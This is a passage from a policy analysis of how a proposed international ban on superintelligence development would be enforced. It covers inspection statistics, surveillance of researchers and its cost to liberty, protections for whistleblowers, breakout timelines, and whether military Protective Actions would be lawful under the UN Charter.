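A Party that suspects a secret site can request a challenge inspection under Article X. If the Executive Council agrees, which requires the consent of both the United States and China, the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The requesting country and the host must both approve the inspectors. A Party does not have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

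Scher and colleagues give no calculation for their limit of 20. Governments have argued over such a number before. In talks on a nuclear test ban in 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. According to War on the Rocks, neither figure came from a technical expert, and each reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections.

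Whether 20 is enough depends largely on how many innocent sites look suspicious. Suppose 1,000 sites might hide a forbidden cluster and two do. Suppose also that a test catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 2% of innocent sites. These numbers are invented, though nuclear safeguards also aim for about a 90% chance of detecting significant diversions of material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). On average, the test would give these results.

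| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Violators** | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| **Innocent sites** | 20 | 978 | 998 |

A site flagged by the test has only about an 8% chance of being guilty, because innocent sites far outnumber guilty ones. An enforcer that bombed every flagged site would destroy about 20 innocent ones for every two guilty ones, and there would still be a 19% chance that at least one violator had escaped. A more sensitive test would catch more violators but would usually produce more false alarms.

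If a site also failed a second, independent test with the same accuracy, the chance that it was guilty would rise to about 80%, and failing a third would raise it above 99%. But each test also clears 10% of violators, so 27% of them would pass at least one of the three. The tests may also not be independent. An aluminium smelter uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat, so it could look suspicious in both satellite images and electricity records. A witness or a purchase record would add more to the case than another measurement of heat.

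Going inside is better still, since anyone who enters a large data centre can see what it is. In this example, 20 inspections would cover almost all of the 22 or so flagged sites if they were all in one country. With 5,000 possible sites, the same test would produce about 100 false alarms, and inspectors would need roughly five years to visit every flagged site.

The host might also refuse, but a refusal wouldn't prove guilt, because an innocent government may have military or commercial secrets to protect. If guilty hosts refused 90% of the time and innocent ones 10%, a flagged site whose host refused would still have only about a 45% chance of being guilty. An enforcer who attacked on that evidence would be wrong more than half the time. Someone almost certain that ASI would kill everyone might think even an 8% chance of guilt justified a strike, so the enforcers most afraid of ASI would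 also be the most likely to bomb innocent sites.

### Military sites

A secret government project would probably be the hardest to find. Article VII allows sensitive sites to rely more on automated checks and to give foreign inspectors less access. Scher and colleagues concede that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and that other countries may find special treatment unfair. They also accept that states may be unable to learn what a rival is doing inside its military facilities. Scher and Thiergart (2025) observe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a state might be able to generate substantial power in secret, so electricity records may not help.

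Supporters reply that even a secret programme needs a supply of chips. Scher and colleagues expect most of these chips to have passed through companies whose sales records inspectors could sample. The programme would also need many people to build and run it, and some of them might fear superintelligence enough to report the programme. These are good reasons to doubt that a state could hide a very large project for long, but they apply less to a small project using chips set aside before the agreement began. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled secret projects, but *Additional research for Plan A* reports that many of the group's team had different intuitions and that they remain very uncertain.

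### Taiwan

Inspectors would need access to TSMC's plants in Taiwan, but China claims the island as its territory and would probably not let it join the agreement as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the way Taiwan handles nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Taiwan could likewise declare that it would follow the ban and open its chip plants to inspection.

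The precedent shows that inspectors can work in Taiwan without settling its legal status, but the chip industry would be more sensitive. The MIRI draft requires the Technical Body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both Washington and Beijing. Taiwan would have to let China see detailed information about its most valuable industry, which Taiwan also regards as protection. Negotiators could limit what inspectors record, but China might then doubt that they were counting every chip.

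The rules on trade would also need changing. Article VI sets a presumption against selling AI chips or chip-making machines to anyone outside a Party. If Taiwan counted as an outsider, its factories could lose access to the Dutch machines they depend on. The sales could go ahead if Taiwan counted as part of China, which would be a Party, but Taiwan would then have to accept a status it rejects. A clause naming Taiwan's factories without saying whose territory they are on might avoid both problems. China and Taiwan would each have a reason to accept it, because the draft would otherwise require unmonitored plants to stop making AI chips.

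## Watching researchers, and the cost to liberty

Inspecting chips does not stop anyone from thinking of a better way to train AI, and testing a new idea often takes very little computing. In a later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher, the MIRI draft's lead author, cites a study of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100s, and the draft lets anyone own sixteen without declaring them. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

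Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a violator would eventually need more chips to be sure a method worked, and would become easier to notice. But a few people could discover the method in an ordinary office. If they shared it, every hidden cluster would become more dangerous. The draft therefore has governments watch people as well as machines.

### Interviews, job records and resident auditors

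Under Article IX, each government would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working near the forbidden topics, tells them where the limits are and punishes violations. The agency would also provide a secure way to report accidental forbidden discoveries. The draft does not set the penalties, but they must be enough to deter violations. Scher and colleagues point to American laws under which people can be imprisoned for revealing nuclear secrets, and suggest in a footnote that states could consider treating the deliberate pursuit of ASI as a crime against humanity.

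Rival governments would want to check compliance themselves. The draft suggests that American and Chinese officials interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in neighbouring fields, while the researcher's own government observes to prevent misconduct. Officials could also keep track of where these people work. American and Chinese auditors could be stationed at former AI laboratories and at organisations whose permitted work closely resembles forbidden work. The United States has had resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978.

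How intrusive this would be depends on how many people it covers. The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates, and adds how many innocent people would come under suspicion if screening wrongly flagged 1% of them, an illustrative rate.

| Group | Estimated size | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds | A few |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 50 |
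| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | 700 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | 10,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Tens or hundreds of thousands |

For the second row, Scher and colleagues added up the contributors that six AI developers had listed for their models, 2,708 in total, and allowed for companies that publish no such lists. The evidence for the first row is weaker: a common belief in the field and a remark by David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget. Luan was talking about who can run a huge project, and many more people might have a good idea and test it on eight chips.

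Scher's later paper lists 28 possible measures, including monitoring software on work computers, phone-free offices, sting operations and polygraphs. The CIA and the National Security Agency give all their staff polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that these work for screening. Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. That is reasonable when screening a few hundred people, but would ruin many innocent careers if officials screened a million.

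Most researchers would probably obey the law. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but admits that the figure is speculative.

### Protecting informants

Scher relies mainly on spies and whistleblowers to find secret projects. Article X of the draft protects anyone who reports a violation in good faith, including suppliers and public officials, and any relatives the report puts at risk. Governments may not dismiss, threaten or imprison them, and must offer them asylum. The article also voids non-disclosure agreements that would silence them. The international nuclear inspection system offers informants no such protection.

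Other rules in the draft weaken these promises. The Coalition Technical Body must keep an informant's name secret, but it must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments. A Chinese engineer who told the Technical Body about a secret Chinese project could be telling the Chinese government too. The draft allows anonymous reports, but a detailed one may reveal who wrote it. If China then punished the engineer, the Executive Council would have to rule that China had broken the agreement, and China could block the ruling. The engineer would do better to report directly to the US government, which Article X permits, though the Chinese government would probably call it espionage.

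After the scientist Vil Mirzayanov revealed secret work on chemical weapons, Russia's prime minister signed a secret decree that retroactively made the revelations a crime, according to *Post Soviet Sakharovs*. Article X would forbid such treatment of whistleblowers, but a government already hiding an ASI project would not hesitate to break that rule.

Rewards might encourage people to report violations. The American securities regulator gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher sees this as a model. The MIRI draft leaves out rewards, and its commentary warns that they could be seen as paying citizens to betray their countries.

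### Seventeen years of secret biology

The Soviet Union hid a huge programme of forbidden research for most of the last two decades of the Cold War. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which outlawed germ weapons but provided for no inspections. An earlier British draft had also banned research, but the two superpowers removed that ban.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the Soviet Union was already breaking the treaty when it signed. It then started a second, larger programme that used genetic engineering to make germs more useful as weapons. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as civilian. At one institute with about 4,200 staff, only 30 had clearance to know that the work's purpose was offensive.

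In 1979 people living downwind of a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk died of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious, but American intelligence on the Soviet biological weapons programme in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value", according to a history summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Western governments learned the programme's scale only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

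The deception continued even after this. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) publishes the notes the Soviet foreign minister used when he assured his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

Supporters of a halt can rightly say that the convention had none of the measures they propose, such as inspections, interviews and asylum for informants. But the case also counts against MIRI's expectation that someone in any large secret network will talk. Thousands of people worked in this one, and more than seventeen years passed before a defector exposed it. An ASI project would only have to stay hidden until it succeeded.

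An AI researcher might have a stronger motive to speak up than a Soviet biologist did, because ASI would kill its own makers, while the Soviet germs were meant for foreigners. But the researcher would have to believe this, and governments can give people reasons to keep quiet. The KGB told Biopreparat's scientists that the United States was secretly doing the same work. This was false, but American agencies had spread disinformation implying it in the late 1960s. When a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons laboratories in 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial. American and Chinese interviews might prevent some of this distrust, but either government could still tell its own scientists that the other was cheating.

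Governments can also pay researchers to do other work. The International Science and Technology Center, which began work in 1994, found peaceful jobs for former Soviet nuclear scientists. Scher and colleagues see it as a precedent for helping AI researchers who lose their jobs because of the ban. Paying 5,000 people $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion annually, far less than the industry spends on chips. But the Soviet scientists mostly needed a salary, whereas some AI researchers want to build superintelligence because they think it would be wonderful, and would turn the money down.

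### Secrets that nobody leaked

Some people would make forbidden discoveries anyway, and governments would then want to keep the discoveries from spreading. The main precedent is the American rule that makes nuclear weapons information secret from the moment it is created. Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, explained that to stop a publication under this rule, the government need not show that anyone leaked the information or that it had ever been classified.

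The writer Howard Morland said that he had used only unclassified sources for his article on the hydrogen bomb in *The Progressive*. Judge Robert Warren nevertheless blocked its publication in March 1979. Warren acknowledged that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe press freedom, but thought that a mistaken ruling in its favor "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." Scher and colleagues defend their restrictions on research in much the same way.

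What happened next is less encouraging for them. The magazine asked Warren to lift the order, but his reply was classified, so the defendants were not allowed to read it. Physicists at a government laboratory sent a senator a letter listing published sources that already contained the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. The government gave up after another newspaper published a letter from an amateur researcher who had also worked out the design, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. Morland's article appeared that November.

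As far as anyone knows, no new country built a hydrogen bomb as a result, because a design is of little use without plutonium or enriched uranium. But a better AI training method would be useful to anyone with enough chips, so secrecy would matter more for AI than it did for the bomb. It would probably also be harder to keep, since the key idea behind a new method can be short enough to explain in one conversation.

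### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might have closed every physics department, but someone would have worked out what they were hiding. Bostrom expects many cities would have been destroyed, and the survivors would have accepted informers, constant police raids and execution on the spot for owning banned materials.

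His hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in important ways. At present, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something terrible, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of half the world's economic output for more than a decade. He claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false.

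To illustrate what protection might require, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI examines the recordings as they come in. If the AI flags something suspicious, an officer watches the feed and can send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that watching everyone in the world would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's income.

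This argument would justify such a system only if individuals or small groups could cause mass destruction with things that are easy to get, some of them could not be deterred, and their preparations were visible early enough for someone to intervene. Where the danger comes from states, Bostrom thinks more domestic surveillance might not help and could make wars between them worse. He has in mind powers to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, such as blowing up a city, a category that does not yet include AI research.

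Even when these conditions hold, Bostrom offers the argument as one consideration to weigh against others, including the danger of tyranny. He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". But he worries that such a system would take years to build, and that a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. A government could build the system in advance and leave it switched off, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits would itself be a risk.

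### From data centres to homes

ASI does not fit Bostrom's extreme case today, because only companies and governments have the hardware to train the largest models. It would come much closer to fitting if methods improved until a home computer was enough to build it.

A rough calculation suggests how soon a home computer could be powerful enough to be dangerous. Suppose the smallest dangerous cluster today has 16 H100s, and a good home computer can do a tenth as much work as one H100. The computing needed would have to fall by a factor of 160. This would take about 4.6 years at the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, or about 1.7 years at the twentyfold rate that a member of their team later estimated. If a ban on research slowed progress to a tenth of its former pace, it would take 46 or 17 years. Progress may not fall in proportion to effort, and one unexpected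 breakthrough could upset these figures, but they show why MIRI regards restrictions on a few thousand researchers as protection for everyone else.

AI that can do research itself could also lead to mass surveillance. Watching human experts would then achieve little, since a violator would need only chips and a copy of the model. Scher proposes software that scans all prompts and responses on monitored chips for signs of forbidden research, and notes that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But people write many of the prompts, often about their health, work or marriages, so the software would be scanning private conversations. It would also need to cover almost every relevant chip, because running a model takes so few.

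Enforcing a halt would therefore require monitoring the general public once dangerous work could be done on computers that ordinary people own. Governments would then have to enter people's homes, electronically or otherwise, or accept that the ban had failed. Scher and colleagues oppose monitoring home computers, but they say so only in the commentary on their draft agreement. Its articles let officials revise the thresholds and the definition of restricted research.

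### The case for liberty and MIRI's reply

A civil libertarian would object long before that point. The ban would make it a crime to investigate certain questions, to teach what is already known about them, or to help a curious colleague. A lecturer in Manchester or Nairobi who had broken no law might have to explain past research to American and Chinese officials and report every change of job. The law would treat knowledge itself as an offence and expertise as grounds for suspicion, whereas free societies normally punish people for what they do with knowledge.

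The damage would spread to neighbouring fields. Because the draft's terms are vague, cautious statisticians, neuroscientists and chip designers would change subjects. Research on making AI safe would suffer too, because it uses many of the same methods. The United States has restricted encryption in a similar way, although the public needs it to bank and shop safely online. It treated encryption as a military technology until 1996 and has issued hundreds of secrecy orders on patents for it.

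Secrecy would also make the ban hard to correct. Critics who suspected the danger was exaggerated could not run the experiments to find out, and officials could classify the evidence on both sides, as the Department of Energy did with the physicists' letter. Scher admits that bad actors could use the monitoring tools for political repression and to suppress legitimate research. The argument from extinction also has no obvious stopping point. If a small chance of extinction justifies interviewing 5,000 people, it seems to justify interviewing 70,000, and eventually putting software on every computer. Bostrom accepts something close to this for his extreme case, in which a country that refused to watch its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community".

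MIRI replies that waiting would lead to more surveillance. While dangerous research still depends on scarce experts and large clusters, governments can stop it by watching a small group and leaving everyone else alone. If they let methods improve for several more years, they may have to choose between monitoring personal computers and living with the danger. Scher and colleagues add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear publications without having become tyrannies. Scher would also have software do most of the checking, so inspectors would see only the suspicious cases.

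This is a good answer to someone who accepts that ASI would probably be lethal, and it gives a libertarian who shares that view a reason to want a ban sooner. It does little to persuade anyone who doubts the danger, who would be giving up real freedoms now to avoid a choice that might never arise. It also weakens with every year of delay, because AI is now speeding up AI research and a ban would probably have to include some monitoring of what people ask AI to do, which the drafters had hoped to avoid by acting early.

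## From suspicion to attack: the decision procedure and the law

When inspectors or spies find signs of a forbidden project, someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough and what to do about it. Articles XI and XII of the MIRI draft set out how a complaint could lead to sanctions and eventually to military force, and Article XV deals with states that leave. The draft justifies force as self-defence, a right that most international lawyers read much more narrowly.

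### A complaint against a member

Under Article XI, any Party that suspects another of breaking the agreement can send it a complaint, with copies to the Executive Council and the director-general of the Coalition Technical Body. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues adapted this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation, and they think even five may be too slow for AI.

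If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the complaining state can take it to the Council and ask for a challenge inspection. The Council can share what it knows, have the Technical Body collect documents, and hold closed sessions with technical experts. It has no deadline for a ruling. If it finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions. The United States or China could block a finding against itself.

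### Protective Actions

Protective Actions under Article XII include cyberattacks to sabotage AI development, seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. A Party may take them against any state or group if it has credible evidence that the target is working towards ASI in violation of the agreement, or is about to. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Before using force, a Party should normally try measures such as trade restrictions, economic sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

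Attackers must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". They may not use the action as a pretext to annex territory, take resources or change a government. As soon as security permits, they must publish a statement that explains the action's purpose, identifies the activities and equipment under attack, and commits them to stop under stated conditions. The action must end once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ceased, the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips, or the attacker itself decides that the threat is over.

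The other Parties promise not to regard a measured Protective Action as a provocation and not to respond with reprisals or sanctions. A Party would have to accept such an attack even on its own data centre. A non-Party has made no such promise and might well retaliate.

Each Party can judge the evidence for itself and attack without permission. The Council reviews only afterwards whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines in Article XI will persuade states to wait for a ruling, but they accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. That is realistic about the United States and China, but the draft also lets every other member attack on its own judgement. If Pakistan joined, it could bomb an Indian data centre on evidence that only Pakistan had examined.

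If the Council found such an attack unjustified, it could respond with the measures it uses against illegal AI work. The draft does not mention compensation. Parties can complain about the misuse of Protective Actions, but the agreement would give no such right to a non-Party whose hospital computers were bombed by mistake.

The draft also lets attackers skip sanctions and the appeal to the Security Council in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". It defines neither term and doesn't specify how long to wait for sanctions to work. Since any large training run gets closer to completion every hour, a government that wants to act quickly could apply this exception to almost all of them.

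### Leaving the agreement

The agreement has no end date. A Party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar clause but requires 90 days' notice, while the MIRI draft requires twelve months. During the notice period, the departing state must move all its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad, to a place the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Once it becomes a non-Party, the remaining Parties may still attack it if it tries to build ASI.

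A state that leaves the agreement is therefore still subject to the ban. Scher and colleagues say that these terms go further than any they could readily find in earlier treaties. They want to avoid a repeat of North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after which Security Council sanctions failed to stop its nuclear programme.

Scher and colleagues suggest some stronger arrangements, which they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would let either side permanently shut down the other's. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or states could put their main data centres in a third country that would seize them if the owner withdrew from the agreement. Reliable switches would be safer than bombing, because a government could stop a rival's training run without killing anyone.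 But Scher and colleagues consider today's chips too insecure for such remote controls.

### Twenty thousand chips outside the ban

Breakout time is how long a violator needs to succeed after starting forbidden work, and it limits how long everyone else can spend deciding what to do. Suppose a non-Party has 20,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost roughly $625 million at 2025 prices, and runs them at 40% of their rated speed. The chips perform 20,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4, or about 7.9 × 10^18, operations a second. They pass the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 35 hours and reach 10^26 in 146 days.

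The table compares this run with the deadlines that would apply if its owner were a Party and another state complained as soon as the run began.

| Time since the start | Computing done, in FLOP | What a Party must have done by then |
|---|---|---|
| 36 hours | 1.0 × 10^24 | Acknowledged the complaint |
| 5 days | 3.4 × 10^24 | Explained what it was doing |
| 6 days | 4.1 × 10^24 | Admitted inspectors, if the Council ordered an inspection on day 5 |
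| 15 days | 1.0 × 10^25 | Nothing more |
| 146 days | 1.0 × 10^26 | Nothing more |

The run would cross the threshold before its owner had to acknowledge the complaint. By the time an explanation was due, the run would have used slightly more computing than DeepSeek-V3's training did. These deadlines apply only between Parties. A non-Party would not have to reply, so the coalition would have to set its own timetable. Sanctions often take months or years to hurt, so the training run might finish first.

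But dozens of models had already passed the Strict Threshold by mid-2025, and none was a superintelligence. If the guess of about 10^27 FLOP for Claude Mythos is right, these 20,000 chips would need four years to match it with the same methods. Better methods, or starting from someone else's trained model, would shorten that time. An enforcer could predict almost to the hour when the run would break the limit, but nobody could predict when, or whether, it would become dangerous.

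The coalition would probably have some warning before the run began, since satellites can usually spot a data centre of this size. Article XII allows Parties to act on evidence that someone is about to start forbidden work, so they could strike while the building was unfinished. They would have the most time at that stage but know the least about the owner's plans, and many owners of 20,000 chips just want to run existing models for paying customers.

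Fewer chips would mean a longer breakout time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments scrapped all AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They decided against this because people would lose the use of existing AI, and they are optimistic that inspections and a willingness to enforce the ban will be enough. The twelve months' notice for withdrawal also depends on those inspections. A departing state that kept control of 20,000 chips for the whole year could perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP before it left.

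### What the Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three exceptions in *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, a summary of a 2024 book chapter on West Point's Articles of War blog. A state may use force on another state's territory with that state's consent, with Security Council authorisation, or in self-defence against an armed attack that has happened or is imminent.

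Consent might make attacks on Parties lawful, since they would have accepted Article XII when they joined. But lawyers disagree about whether a state can agree to force years in advance and lose the right to object later. Turkey relied on a 1960 treaty when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, and lawyers still dispute whether that treaty permitted the invasion.

Under a basic rule of international law, codified in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot impose duties on a non-Party without its consent. The United States and China could not forbid Brazil to train an AI by signing a treaty with each other. Nor could their treaty create a new right to attack outsiders, because the UN Charter overrides any other treaty that conflicts with it. A state that has withdrawn once accepted that it would remain a target after leaving, which gives its former partners a slightly better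 argument for attacking it.

The draft therefore relies on self-defence, and its Article XII cites Article 51 of the Charter, which preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read these words literally, so that a state must wait until an attack has begun. Most lawyers, however, also allow force against an imminent attack, and the classic test for this comes from the *Caroline* dispute. In 1837 a British force crossed from Canada into New York and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means and no moment of deliberation". An attack on a five-month training run would be hard to justify under this test, because the attacking state would have time to deliberate.

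Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, claiming anticipatory self-defence against a future nuclear attack. The UN Security Council strongly condemned the raid in *Resolution 487* (1981) as a "clear violation" of the Charter. All fifteen members voted in favour, including the United States. Yudkowsky named this raid as the nearest precedent for bombing a data centre in a country outside the treaty. The raid shows that a government might carry out such an attack, but the Council's condemnation counts against the claim that the attack would be lawful.

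### Lawyers who would stretch self-defence

Some lawyers think the *Caroline* test is too strict when a surprise attack could kill millions. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, proposed a looser test in 2003 and applied it to Israel's strikes on Iran's nuclear programme in *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (Articles of War, 2025). Under his test, a state may strike first if its enemy intends to attack, has the means to do so, and this is the last chance to mount an effective defence. If any of these conditions is missing, the strike is preventive and needs the Security Council's approval. Schmitt thought reasonable people could disagree about the strikes on Iran, partly because Iran had no nuclear weapon and was due to hold talks with the United States two days later. But he also thought a state should have more leeway when its survival is at stake.

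Nicholas Tsagourias of the University of Sheffield went further in *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* (Articles of War, 2025) and called the strikes lawful. He draws on two sets of principles, from the think tank Chatham House and the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem. Under both, whether an attack is imminent depends on how soon it would come, how severe it would be, how likely it is, and whether there will be another chance to stop it. Tsagourias says that the United States, Britain and Australia have adopted this approach. He argues that the right of self-defence would mean little to a country that had to wait for a nuclear strike, because it might not survive to defend itself.

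Supporters of the MIRI draft could make the same argument about ASI. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody could defend themselves once it existed, and no attack could be worse. But Schmitt's test also requires an enemy that has irrevocably committed itself to attack, and a government that builds ASI to cure diseases or get rich does not intend to attack anyone. Lawyers like Schmitt and Tsagourias have loosened the rules on when a state may respond to an attack, but the draft's supporters would also need them to accept that a catastrophic accident in someone else's laboratory counts as one.

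The danger is also hard to prove. In March 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended American strikes on Iran by saying that Israel had been about to attack, and that Iran would have retaliated against American forces. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026) objects that this adds a second uncertain prediction to a legal argument that is already weak with one. The case for attacking a data centre would depend on at least three predictions: that the project would produce ASI, that its makers would lose control of it, and that it would then kill people. If each had an 80% chance given the one before, the catastrophe would have a 51% chance, well below the near certainty that Schmitt's test requires.

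### Lawyers who would not

Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam, rejects the wider reading in Articles of War's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025). He thinks it would make self-defence almost the same as preventive war. He finds no sign that states have accepted a right to use force to stop others getting weapons of mass destruction. They condemned the Osirak raid, and their silence after Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007 does not amount to approval. Nearly all states would have to accept such a right before it became law.

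This appears to be the majority view. Marko Milanovic, another international lawyer, wrote in June 2025 that most of his colleagues consider preventive self-defence "legally untenable", according to Middle East Eye. Even Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, who suggested that Israel's strikes might be lawful as part of a war that had already started, agreed in an article for the Israel Democracy Institute that using force against a threat that is not imminent is probably unlawful.

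The American government also cited an existing war to justify its 2026 attack on Iran. Its ambassador wrote to the Security Council that the United States was defending itself and Israel (McBrien, *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on ‘Operation Epic Fury’ to UNSC*, 2026). In April the U.S. State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) described the attack as the latest round of an ongoing conflict. A former drafter of such letters found the case unconvincing in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026). The coalition could not use this argument against a country that none of its members had been fighting.

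Gill allows that some unlawful attacks may be excusable, and gives NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 as a possible example. Such an attack might earn some tolerance if a negotiated settlement was practically impossible and the attackers used no more force than the emergency required. The conditions in Article XII, especially those on last resort and narrow targets, would help an attacker make this case. This is probably the best defence available for bombing a non-Party without the Security Council's approval, but the draft claims that the attack would be lawful, not merely excusable.

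### Applying the law to AI

Corn and Jensen asked whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI research, and concluded that the research was "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack. This rules out a military response in self-defence. They treated AI as a source of economic and military power, so they did not address the argument about extinction. They also thought some cyber operations, such as corrupting the data used to train a model, would be too mild to count as force and might be lawful if they did not coerce the Chinese government. The mildest Protective Actions are therefore easier to defend legally than airstrikes.

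More recent writing suggests that the law on dangerous technology is incomplete. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, finds "glaring inadequacies" in how the Charter and the laws of war deal with military preparations in peacetime, and proposes a new body of rules for them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that human rights law already obliges states to cooperate against the threat from AI. If that is right, a government could cite this duty to defend a ban or other restrictions on AI development at home, but the duty would not entitle it to bomb another country.

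Even a state with a right to use force has to choose its targets lawfully. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* examines the March 2026 drone strikes on two data centres in the United Arab Emirates, which cut people off from banking and food-delivery apps. A data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an "effective contribution to military action" through its current or expected use, and if destroying it would give the attacker a definite military advantage. The prevailing view is that attackers must treat it as civilian if they are in doubt. A company's data centre used to train a general-purpose model for sale might not meet this test, unless lawyers accepted that an uncontrolled ASI was a kind of weapon.

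Many data centres have both military and civilian users. The United States and Israel would treat such a building as wholly military, while the International Committee of the Red Cross would have attackers count damage to the civilian servers inside as civilian harm. Either way, attackers may not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. This rule would still apply despite the draft's weaker instruction to limit harm where practical.

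The Security Council could solve most of these legal problems. It can authorise force against a threat to peace without waiting for an armed attack, and its decisions bind all UN members, including those that never joined the agreement. Iranians.global recounts the United Nations' position under Secretary-General Kofi Annan, which was that anyone with good arguments for preventive force should take them to the Council, and that if the Council refused, there would "by definition" be time to try something else. Supporters of the ban would dispute this second claim, since a single veto could block the request while the training continued.

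### Why the threat is in writing

Scher and colleagues make the threat of force explicit because they think the ban depends on deterrence, and a clear threat deters better than a vague one. They note that similar agreements often leave the possibility of force implicit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, has no clause about bombing reactors. They aim the threat at governments that wrongly believe ASI would be good for them. Making the threat explicit also let Scher and colleagues add conditions for using force, which other states could use to judge whether an attack was an abuse.

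Others who want to deter such projects also favor open threats. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* urges the United States to make clear, without waiting for a treaty, that it will retaliate against any rival project that threatens stability. But an open threat works only if those who make it can carry it out in time. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that Yudkowsky's original proposal assumed other countries could see dangerous progress and interrupt it before anyone built smarter-than-human AI. They can't be sure of doing so when the breakout time is unknown.

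Openness also creates a legal problem. Article 2(4) prohibits threats as well as attacks, and the International Court of Justice said in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be. If preventive force is unlawful, as most lawyers think, a treaty that threatened to bomb non-Parties would break the Charter even if nobody ever carried out the threat. Governments have so far avoided this problem by defending each attack on a nuclear programme as a response to particular circumstances. Article XII would instead give every member a standing permission to attack, and a state that had refused to join could reasonably see the treaty's signing as a hostile act.

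## What past attacks on weapons programmes achieved

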